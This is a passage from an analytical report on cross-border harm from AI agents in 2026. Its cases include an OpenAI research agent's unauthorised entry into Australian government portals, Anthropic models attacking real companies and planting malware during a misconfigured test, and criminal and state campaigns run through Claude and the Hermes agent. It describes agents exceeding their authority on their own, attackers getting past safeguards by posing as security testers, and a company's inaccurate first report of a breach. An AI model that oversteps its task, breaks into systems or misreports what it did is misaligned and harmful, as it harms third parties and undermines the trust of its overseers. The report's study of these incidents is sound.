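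GovTech describes the damage in two of the cases. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It continued after identifying the system as real. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software on a public download platform, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen systems downloaded it, including one at a security company that routinely examines such files.

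Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident on 9 September, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed it, and staff found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. According to OffSeq's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026), the model gained administrator access, altered settings and read personal information. It apparently believed that the test permitted all this.

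Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about one per 47,000, but that rate is a poor guide to how agents behave in everyday use. The models had been told to hack something, and Anthropic had removed their usual safeguards for the test. The search was also incomplete, as the fourth case showed.

In a related case, the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a setup error cannot be the whole explanation.

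The reported Meta case is only marginal evidence here, because the agent exposed Meta's own data and did not enter anyone else's system. *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a page by Oso, which sells access-control software, reports that an agent's unsanctioned action left sensitive company and user data open to unauthorised employees for about two hours. Meta confirmed that nobody had mishandled user data.

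Volunteers have reported similar behaviour in Chinese models. Their October note on Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page says that MiniMax and GLM models, as well as xAI's Grok 4.5, tried to get around website restrictions during benchmark runs. The volunteers did not establish that any attempt worked. A Chinese model acting on an American website does not necessarily have a cross-border effect, because an American may be running it.

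### Which cases crossed a border

The table uses the organisations' locations because the machines may be elsewhere. The delay is the time from the first known activity to the first known notice to the affected organisation or the public.

| Case | Origin | Place affected | Assigned task | Damage | Who found it | Delay before notice | Border crossed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | OpenAI, US | German-language site with an Austrian host | Probably research questions | Hours of clean-up | Moderator saw spam; Von Arx and Byrd identified agents | Over 3 months | Certain |
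| Library and Archives Canada | Unknown | Canada, through a Portuguese archive | Probably finding old divorce records | None seen | Transluce | About 4 months | Certain |
| US Education Department | Probably OpenAI, US | US, through a Portuguese archive | Probably a school-statistics question | No impact on services, according to the department | Transluce | Over 3 months | Certain, but only because of the archive |
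| UN trade statistics | Probably OpenAI, US | UN body in Geneva | Probably looking up statistics | None shown | Howard-Jones | About 5 months | Very likely |
| Other message-board sites | Probably OpenAI, US | Several countries, including Canada and Poland | Probably research questions | Unwanted posts | Several investigators | About 2 to 4 months | Very likely |
| New Mexico library and Data USA | OpenAI for Data USA; unknown for the library | US | Probably looking up data | None seen | Transluce | About 4 months | Not shown |
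| Hugging Face | OpenAI, US | US company | Cybersecurity test | Breach of parts of its infrastructure | Hugging Face | OpenAI confirmed its role 5 days after Hugging Face's announcement | Not shown |
| Anthropic, first three cases | Anthropic, US | Three unnamed organisations | Breaking into a fictional target | Live data accessed; 15 systems downloaded malware | Anthropic | One organisation still uncontacted when Anthropic published | Unknown |
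| Anthropic, fourth case | Anthropic, US | Unnamed third party | Cybersecurity test | Settings altered; personal information read | Anthropic | Up to 8 months | Unknown |

The agents in the Canadian case certainly crossed a border, even though nobody knows who ran them. They used a Portuguese archive and reached a Canadian agency, so at least one of the two was foreign wherever the agents were run. The same reasoning applies to the Education Department case, although the archive may have been the only foreign organisation involved.

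Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so that attack may have stayed within the United States. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* notes that Anthropic did not name the affected organisations, so outsiders cannot tell where they are based.

The cases that certainly crossed a border did little damage, and the more damaging ones may have been domestic. The main exception is the Australian government's disclosure that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files. In the other cases, the agents could have reached a foreign victim just as easily, since neither a matching company name nor a public download platform keeps an agent within one country. This is a reason to expect damaging intrusions abroad, but it does not show that the Anthropic or Hugging Face cases crossed a border.

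### Weaknesses in the evidence

The absence of successful intrusions in Urlquery's public log is weak evidence that none occurred, because the log leaves out private scans and anything the agents did by other routes. In the Australian case, the log contains only failed attempts on the health institute's site, but on the day Transluce published them, the prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites.

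OpenAI confirmed its link to the wiki and Hugging Face incidents. The evidence linking it to the Data USA and UNCTAD incidents is persuasive but circumstantial, because it depends on overlaps with the wiki activity. In its October notes, Transluce also includes cases for which it names neither the model nor the operator.

Companies hold the best records but also have an interest in how the cases look. Without Anthropic's disclosure, its four incidents might have stayed secret, because the first three organisations had not noticed anything. It seems unlikely that a company would invent such an incident, so the disclosures are good evidence that these intrusions happened, but much weaker evidence that there were no others. The outside investigators also have interests, since a forensics company gains business from alarming findings.

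Most of the data the agents took was already public, which greatly reduces the harm. Their conduct is more worrying. Agents with dull research questions tried to break into websites that had refused them, adapting in a way that a conventional script does not. Cable and colleagues suggest that the agents may have learned this over one or more training runs, as the activity changed from simple lookups in November to attempted intrusions by May. They say the evidence is consistent with this but does not prove it, and it is weaker still because the November agents may not have been the same ones.

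### What the companies said and did

OpenAI calls the wiki incident a case of misalignment, meaning the system did not follow human intentions. In a statement reported by Satter, the company conceded that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand" and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It promised a reporting framework within weeks. In August it had briefly paused some model training to add safety measures, and it later offered the UN a briefing.

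On 9 September OpenAI said that its wider review had found no other incident matching the severity or scale of the one at Hugging Face. According to Smalley, OpenAI had known about the Australian breach since mid-August. The statement may still be accurate, but it depends on OpenAI's judgement of what counts as severe, and readers at the time could not have known that the lesser cases included a breach involving a government's non-public files.

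Anthropic mainly attributes its four incidents to the misconfigured test environment. That explains how the models reached the internet and why a model might take a real system for part of the exercise, but not why one model carried on after recognising a real company. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic is most concerned about the recklessness of Mythos 5. Anthropic has notified the affected parties, and at the end of August it was still analysing its first three incidents and the British one.

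The people affected heard late or not at all. Leitner had heard nothing from OpenAI by 9 September, eleven weeks after the main activity on his wiki stopped. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had found the agents and shut them down, which would mean that someone at the company knew about them in June.

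No US law required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The European Commission has confirmed receiving a report on it, but would not say when. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but TNW points to two gaps. There is no obvious deadline for reporting unintended behaviour that causes no concrete damage. The duty to report also begins only once a model is on the market, and OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal and had never been released.

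## Health care and the Australian government portals

The breach of a Medicare statistics portal is probably the best-documented case of an AI agent breaking into a foreign system without being told to. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI and the Australian government have described the breach, and in November 2026 a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament.

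### The question about skin medicines

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not plan to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. According to the company's statement, quoted at length in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), this work includes research questions on many subjects, which the model is supposed to answer from published statistics. One question asked how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria.

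The agent had trouble finding the figure. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on the tabled documents, reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics agency. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service between about 4 and 5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, runs this site. The agent found a way into the non-public part of the site without an account or password.

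Once inside, the agent ran commands, looked through source code and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. It also wrote files to the server. According to OpenAI, it was looking for the spending figure throughout.

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached anyone's medical records. In ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators did not believe the agent had accessed personal information and had no evidence of a wider compromise of Services Australia's network. He described the portal as a public-facing site with non-sensitive information.

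In its first email to Services Australia, on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed any credentials, but by the end of the month the company listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The later account is probably more reliable because it is less flattering to OpenAI. How serious the retrieval was depends on what the credentials gave access to, since a password taken from a harmless statistics site may also work on a more sensitive system.

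### The other three agencies

OpenAI's review found activity at three more Australian agencies. The dates in the table come from *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Agency | What the agents did | What they obtained | When OpenAI told the agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Entered the non-public part of the Medicare statistics service, ran commands and wrote files | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | 10 September |
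| Victorian Department of Health | Used an exposed access key to query a reporting system | Reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Sent requests through a public crime map | System settings, logs and website metadata | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Queried chart data; tried to bypass access controls and failed | Aggregate statistics, apparently all public | 24 September |

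These cases differ in seriousness. The crime map gives any visitor's browser the credentials for such requests, so "break-in" seems too strong a word, even though the system returned more than a visitor would normally see. OpenAI considers it unclear whether the information in the Victorian case should have been accessible.

In the public scanning log, Cable and colleagues found attempts to break in to the Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June, after the Medicare entry. The timeline from the tabled documents puts a failed attempt before that entry. Both can be right if agents returned to the institute, perhaps while working on another question. It is safer to treat the activity on 20 and 21 June as separate from the Medicare case than as a step towards it.

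OpenAI did not disclose the institute's case at first because the activity "seemed consistent with public access", according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). That fairly describes the downloads but not the attempts to get past access controls. The institute had good reason to want to know about those attempts, even though they failed.

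### Where the three months went

News of the Medicare entry took about three months to reach the prime minister's office, and the tabled documents show where the delays occurred. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia. The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials nine days later.

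OpenAI sent its notice to an address meant for security tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. OpenAI had better channels available. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, notes that chief executive Sam Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September and that another OpenAI executive met senior officials on 14 September. Apparently neither executive raised the breach. On 16 September OpenAI published a new framework for reporting misaligned behaviour and disclosed several incidents, but left this one out. The first technical discussion with officials took place on 22 September, and Albanese, who was in New York, announced the breach the next day.

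OpenAI says it waited because it wanted to investigate and give the government a full account. The account was wrong, which weakens this defence. After four weeks of checking, OpenAI still wrote in its email that there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. An earlier, rougher warning would have let Services Australia begin its own investigation in August.

### The apology and the government's review

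OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, apologised for both the unauthorised access and the company's response. OpenAI has since cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, where models now read stored copies of web pages. It also says its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff. Cutting off access, if it works as described, is a stronger safeguard than monitoring because it does not depend on anyone noticing the agent in time.

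The company also promised a taskforce of outside Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026) reported that the government ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems.

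The main official inquiry, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, though it called the company's later engagement constructive. It also found that the government's procedures work well for malicious cyberattacks but were not designed to recognise an incident of this kind, so officials were slow to consider its wider implications. The review regards the immediate damage as less significant than what the case revealed about the country's preparedness.

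On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report cyber incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The review also suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence for companies that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. In early December these were still plans, with legislation expected in 2027.

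It is unclear whether OpenAI will face any penalty for the June breach. Hall reports in *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* that Albanese promised "legal consequences" in September. In November, when a journalist asked him whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. One of the recommendations is to encourage AI companies to do more research and training in Australia to "maximise leverage" over them, which suggests the government feels it has too little now. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom Hall interviewed, expects Australia and OpenAI to resolve the matter because Australia wants the company there. A country that OpenAI cared less about, or that was on bad terms with Washington, might not get an apology or a witness.

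### What the Medicare case proves

The case shows that an ordinary research task set in one country can lead to unauthorised access to a public health body in another. The evidence is very good because the company and the government agree on the central facts despite their opposing interests. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything, so the case is more informative about everyday work than the Hugging Face attack.

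No patient is known to have been hurt. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and the known harm is mainly the time staff spent investigating and repairing the system. The case is also weak evidence about the agents that customers can buy, because the model was experimental and lacked the usual safeguards. It can't be used to calculate how often such incidents happen, because the four agencies are only the Australian part of what OpenAI found when it searched billions of runs.

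### How a patient could be hurt

An agent cannot change anyone's treatment from a statistics server. To hurt a patient, it would need to change something that doctors, pharmacists or patients rely on. It could do this by breaking in or, more simply, by using access a hospital had given it. The deleted databases and exposed patient records that Stein cites are real damage, but more would have to happen before a patient received the wrong treatment. The examples below are hypothetical.

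A hospital in one country might hire a foreign company whose agent looks for duplicate patient records. The agent finds two women with the same name and birthday and merges their records. One of them is allergic to penicillin, but the merged record keeps the other woman's allergy field, which is empty. The hospital's system sends the new version to the allergic woman's family doctor and pharmacy, so the same error is now in three places. Months later, a doctor prescribes her penicillin. If she is conscious, someone could still prevent the harm by asking her about allergies.

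There is less time to catch the mistake with prescriptions. Suppose an agent renews a blood pressure drug at last year's dose because it missed the doctor's note halving the dose. The pharmacist is then the main safeguard. If the agent handles 10,000 renewals a week and gets 1% wrong, it makes 100 errors a week. Pharmacists who catch 95% of these would let 5 through. If they grew used to the agent being right and caught only 80%, 20 would reach patients.

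These percentages are illustrative, but they show why slow detection matters so much in health care. Services Australia first saw OpenAI's email 12 weeks after the intrusion. In that time, the imaginary agent would send out 60 wrong prescriptions in the first case and 240 in the second. Some would do no harm, but others might be dangerous.

Mistakes with appointments can be harder to spot, even though appointments look less risky. An agent might take a patient's silence as a refusal and cancel a follow-up scan. The patient assumes the hospital will write, while the hospital's system shows a closed case. Nothing looks wrong until the disease has advanced, and by then it may be very difficult to show that the cancellation changed the outcome.

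Agents that order medical supplies can harm people who have no connection with them or their deployers. The Canadian wholesaler's agent might order amoxicillin in the wrong strength, but a warehouse worker would probably notice. A rumoured shortage would be more troublesome if purchasing agents for many hospitals each ordered a little extra. This would be an interaction failure, because each order would be reasonable on its own but together they would empty the manufacturer's stock. The patients who go without may be in a country where no hospital uses agents. Human buyers also hoard, so agents would mainly make the hoarding faster.

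In all four examples a person could still catch the error, and hospital staff have long experience of checking one another's work. The danger is greatest when the agent's change looks like a colleague's routine entry, because nobody has a reason to check it.

### A medical chatbot built on a foreign model

Foreign AI can also contribute to a patient's injury without any person or agent entering a system abroad. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a Southeast Asian firm whose medical advice chatbot gives people inaccurate health information. The firm built the chatbot on a US company's open model, which other companies can download and adapt, such as some versions of Meta's Llama.

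Suppose the American model has learned the wrong interval between doses of a children's fever medicine. The firm downloads the model, trains it further on conversations in the local language and runs it on its own servers. The extra training makes the answers more fluent but doesn't correct the error, and nobody tests the model's answers about that medicine. A father asks how often he can give it, follows the answer and gives his daughter too much.

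The model crossed the border when the firm downloaded it, perhaps a year earlier. No data needs to leave the country when the father asks his question, so a firewall, an allowlist or a rule against sending data abroad would have made no difference.

Tran argues that errors in a base model spread across the applications that companies build on it and through successive rounds of adaptation. The same wrong interval could turn up in a clinic's chatbot in one country and a pharmacy's app in another. A cloud service, by contrast, usually has an identifiable provider and a contract. Corrections may also spread less easily than errors. The American developer could publish a corrected model, but it could not make the firm install it, and if the firm did, it would have to repeat its own training.

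In this hypothetical example, the American model may not be to blame. The local firm chose it, adapted it and offered it for medical use, and may have introduced the error itself. Putting the father's question to the original model would be a partial check. If it gave the same wrong interval, the error probably came from there, but the firm could still have tested its product before selling it. Tran considers the local firm's liability relatively clear and the foreign developer's unsettled.

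Whether this counts as cross-border harm depends on the definition. Tran includes any harm whose chain of causes extends beyond one state, which clearly covers the chatbot. A definition that requires the agent to be run or directed from another country would exclude it, because the firm, its servers and the child are all in the same country. The narrower definition is easier to apply to incidents like the Medicare breach, but a government that relied on it alone would overlook a dependence on foreign models that may affect many more patients.

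The chatbot is not yet an agent either, because the father decides what to do with its advice. If the firm connected the same model to a pharmacy's ordering system, the wrong interval could lead directly to a wrong order, and the father might never see the advice behind it.

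## Attacks on foreign targets that people ran through agents

The attacks described here count as misuse because a person wanted each break-in and used an agent to carry it out, unlike the Medicare portal case, in which nobody told the agent to break in. Most of the evidence comes from an AI developer that found attackers among its users, and from security companies that found files the attackers had left exposed online.

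### One extortionist, at least 17 organisations

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. In about a month, the operation may have affected at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Most of the ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin.

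The criminal gave the agent a file of standing instructions with a cover story about authorised security testing. The instructions left the agent a lot of freedom. It helped decide how to enter each network and which data to take, used stolen financial records to estimate how much the victim could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. Anthropic does not say what percentage of the work the agent did.

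The stolen data included patient information, bank details and US social security numbers, so the thefts harmed people's privacy even though the criminal didn't lock any computers. Anthropic, which knows about the case from the criminal's use of Claude, does not say whether any victim paid or whether any patient's care was disrupted. It also does not say which country the criminal operated from. Its reconstruction of the instruction file includes a request for replies in Russian, but that is weak evidence of where the criminal lives. Anthropic describes the targets as international, so at least some of the thefts must have crossed a border wherever the criminal was.

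### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a better organised operation. The attackers tried to break into the systems of roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

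People chose the targets and built a system in which several copies of Claude worked together. They told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests, and they split the attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. The agents then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. A person had to approve the break-in, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what data to take. Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

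The most quoted figure from the case is that AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic derived it from the pace and volume of requests, so it measures how much of the work AI did, not who controlled the attack. In one example from the full report, the agent worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. The person therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the time, which included deciding to attack.

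The agents were also unreliable. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its statement that the agents had made thousands of requests per second. They had made thousands of requests, often several per second.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents took data from some of the victims, but it named none of them and did not give the amount.

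### Five cases from 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The table shows five of the report's cyber cases, which Anthropic reconstructed mainly from what the attackers did with Claude.

| Suspected attackers | Targets | What agents did | What people did | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian-speaking spies | Over 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with some in the Middle East, Asia and North Africa | Much of the operation, including altering malware that security software had detected | Chose each target and refined the workflows | Over 300,000 identity records from a North African authority; mail from at least eight organisations |
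| Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Nearly all the work in one large theft | Set general goals and demanded payment | Over a terabyte from one company; data of about 200 organisations that were customers of another |
| Chinese speakers, probably in Changsha | About 50 organisations in China and abroad | Ran constant searches for weaknesses and collected information | Built the tools and took part in break-ins | Citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency; students' personal data |
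| A Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel-booking and financial companies, then about 30 AI companies | Tested many targets, partly without supervision | Set the scope for each target | About 26 gigabytes from one victim; keys to AI services |
| One French-speaking activist | 42 organisations, including European parties, media and think tanks | Explored systems and checked possible weaknesses | Chose the targets and directed the agents | Access to at least 14 organisations; party donors' and members' records |

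Not every attack in the table crossed a border. The activist may live in the same country as some of the victims. The suspected Russian spies had victims in several countries, so they did reach foreign organisations. The theft of the identity records is one of the clearest cross-border harms so far.

The Changsha group's agents scouted governments in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, while its members concentrated their hands-on work on victims inside China. Perhaps the agents let the group look into foreign networks that its members would not have spent their own time on. But this is only one group, and Anthropic chose its cases for being notable rather than typical.

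### Taiwan, July 2026

An Israeli security company, Dream, found an online archive of 1,395 files from an attack on an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) gives the fullest account of Dream's findings. Up to eight agents at a time carried out 12 waves of attacks over about four days, compromising 85 government accounts and taking more than 2,500 personnel records. The agents changed tactics when blocked and checked one another's findings, without a person directing each step. They exploited well-known kinds of weaknesses, such as predictable passwords.

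Accounts differ on how far the attackers got. Lagonsin writes that the campaign moved into a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. But the part of Dream's report that appears in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* says only that the attackers scanned them for weaknesses. It is safer to count these organisations as targets than as victims.

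Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed part of the story, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026). The ministry said it had detected attacks from overseas on government agencies in July that combined manual work with AI agents, and that the agencies had dealt with the problem. It did not mention China, and the statement Reuters reported included none of Dream's figures.

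Dream called the attack "near-autonomous", while the ministry's description allows for more human involvement. Dream itself noted that such a system needs careful adjustment to work. The files might show how much the attackers did by hand during those four days, but Dream declined to share them with Reuters.

### Thailand's finance ministry

A few days later, the security company Hunt.io and the security researcher Bob Diachenko discovered an attack in progress, which they describe in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026). Between 9 and 13 July they found 585 files on an open server in Hong Kong, including attack code, stolen passwords and output from Hermes, an agent that anyone can download for free. The attacker had set Hermes to run commands without asking for approval.

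The investigators concluded that the attacker had compromised several systems at the ministry. Inside the network, the agent looked for ways to gain more control and searched a folder with personnel records going back to 2012. The investigators found no evidence that any data left the ministry, so the intrusion is the only confirmed damage.

Hunt.io and Diachenko describe the operation as largely driven by Hermes, but the five agent logs they list only record exploration after the attacker was already inside. Nobody has established how the attacker first got in or whether the agent was involved in that step.

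The ministry had not acknowledged the incident when The Record published *Hackers used autonomous AI agent to spy on Thailand's finance ministry*. Thai officials announced better defences against attacks involving AI agents but did not mention this one.

### What the agents changed

Most obviously, agents let an attacker hit more targets. A person can pay attention to only a few networks at a time, but an attacker can start another copy of an agent for each new victim. The Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's table attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days by repeating one method with small adjustments.

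Agents are also fast. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. An organisation that checks for security problems once a day, as Services Australia did with its inbox for security tips, could lose its data before anyone looks.

Language barriers used to give foreign organisations a little protection, because attackers had to understand their documents and write to their staff. The best evidence that AI weakens this protection comes from a case of fraud. Anthropic's August 2025 report described North Koreans who got remote jobs at technology companies to raise money for their government. They appeared unable to do basic technical work or communicate professionally without Claude. They mostly used it as an assistant, but an agent that reads files and writes ransom notes has the same language skills.

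Whether agents reduce the skill an attacker needs is harder to establish. Anthropic claims that sophisticated attacks no longer need sophisticated attackers. Yet two members of the Changsha group were studying computing at university, and one of them had interned at a security company. They seem more like trained people doing the work of a larger team than like beginners. These case reports don't compare similar attackers with and without an agent, which would be necessary to measure the difference.

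### Newly possible, or only cheaper?

Attacks from abroad were already routine in 2025, when Taiwan's security bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure. Anthropic acknowledges that none of the operations in its September report depended on an entirely new technique, and that a person directed every step of several of the most serious ones.

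Sceptics can also point to a case in which the agent failed. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied an attacker in Zhuhai, China, who ran Hermes with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In a session in May 2026, the agent chose targets in China, found public attack code and tried to use it, but did not get into anything. The attacker manually took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other systems. The attacker's most persistent effort, against a government body in Malaysia, was also manual. The agent exposed the operation by making the attacker's files public. Unit 42 still considers the method viable, because only details of the targets' settings stopped the agent.

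People can also do serious damage without an agent. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (July 2026)* (2026), from the EU institutions' cybersecurity service, describes a criminal who used valid login details to wipe Romania's land registry and disrupt property sales across the country. The entry doesn't mention AI. The same brief also describes an extortion attack, driven by an AI model, that encrypted and deleted critical data.

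For a government with its own hackers, agents mainly make foreign attacks cheaper. A large enough fall in cost also changes who gets attacked. Suppose an attempt takes $20,000 of skilled labour and one in ten succeeds. The attacker needs more than $200,000 from each success to make a profit. If an agent cuts the cost to $1,000, the attacker needs only a little more than $20,000, even if the success rate falls to one in twenty. A small clinic abroad that was not worth attacking before might now be a profitable target. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic makes the same argument about marginal targets.

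AI may make a larger difference for people working alone. The French-speaking activist got into at least 14 organisations and built a search engine that let anyone look up people linked to a political movement. One very good programmer might have managed that without AI, but few would have had the time, so AI seems to have made such work practical rather than possible for the first time.

### The British test

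The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what models can do on "cyber ranges", simulated networks in which a model starts with some access and must carry out the rest of an attack by itself. AISI acknowledges that these ranges have lacked the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-guarded real network, and that models faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete a complex simulation of a company network, which again had no active defences.

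On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. The two OpenAI models compromised a simulated company network in every run they completed, without human help. AISI had hardened the network and planted no way in, and both models did original security research to get through. The median cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

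The test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The test is therefore strong evidence that an agent can work its way through a hardened network that nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that one could break into a guarded foreign ministry from outside.

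Still, the result weakens the sceptics' case. DeepSeek's failures in May involved one model and one set of targets, and newer models can do far more. Safeguards may keep most customers from using the strongest models this way, but attackers have repeatedly got past them by claiming to be security testers. Attackers can also use open models, since nobody controls access to them. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI found that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. If that gap holds, attackers could download a model comparable to the Astra models during 2027, though AISI has cautioned that its finding does not predict whether open models will match the most recent jumps.

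### Who publishes the evidence

Dream, Hunt.io and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so they gain from alarming findings. Anthropic, which sells the model that many of these attackers used, has mixed incentives, because a report of misuse is embarrassing but also makes its model look powerful and its staff vigilant.

The most credible findings are therefore the ones that benefit the publisher little, such as the passwords Claude made up or the failed attacks in Unit 42's report. Claims that an attack was the first of its kind, or would have needed a whole team without AI, deserve more doubt. Outside confirmation, such as that from Taiwan's ministry, also adds credibility.

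The known cases are probably a skewed sample. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude, and an attacker who runs an open model on a private computer leaves no record with any developer. Investigators learned of the Thai operation and the details of the Taiwanese one because files were exposed on the internet. More careful attackers may have carried out similar attacks unnoticed.

### From the attacker to a state

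To identify an attacker, investigators may trace an attack to a server, then to the person using it, and then to whoever employs or directs that person. In the Thai case, they found the server and a few clues about the person, including a Chinese word in a password. Dream had only signs that the operator in Taiwan worked in Chinese. Neither company named a known group or a government. A Chinese speaker may live outside China, or may not be working for anyone.

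Anthropic went further in the 2025 espionage case, stating with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It may have good grounds, but its report does not include them. It was more careful about the Russian-speaking spies, writing that their methods and targets were consistent with Russian state espionage. In the Changsha case, it identified a probable city and two students, and found that some of the material the group collected matched a state's intelligence interests, though the same would be true of material collected by a freelancer hoping to sell to the state.

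Agents make some clues about who is behind an attack less useful. Investigators used to treat sophistication as a sign that a government was behind an attack, but Anthropic now considers that sign unreliable. When attackers use stolen keys to AI services, their activity looks like the key owner's. The attackers in Taiwan, Thailand and Zhuhai all used Hermes, but so many people have downloaded it that this is almost no evidence of a connection between them.

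Even strong technical evidence does not settle whether a state is legally responsible for an attack, because that depends on separate rules about whose acts count as the state's. Governments may take years to accuse one another in public. According to CERT-EU, the EU did not formally attribute a 2019–2020 attack on Austria's foreign ministry to the Russia-linked group Turla until July 2026.

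## Energy: evidence from blackouts, grid models and tests

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent disrupting another country's energy supply. A few incidents in 2026 came close, but in each, either the power stayed on or nobody has shown that an agent was involved.

In July a British power plant went offline for four days. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) recounts a Telegraph story whose sources blamed Iranian hackers. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed a cyber incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name it, and the shutdown had no noticeable effect on national supply. If the sources are right about Iran, this was cross-border harm, but nothing published about the attack mentions AI. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the type of plant and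 the devices the hackers reached remain unknown.

In August, US agencies warned that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps and switches. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* describes mostly scouting and testing, with no confirmed destruction. AI also played a smaller role than it would in an attack run by an agent, because a script does not choose its own next step.

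The July attack on Taiwan involved agents, and its targets included energy companies. CBINEWS's *自主AI攻击逼近"动能灾难"红线，关键基础设施安全拉响警报* (2026), a Chinese trade press article, counts these companies as victims but mentions no loss of power.

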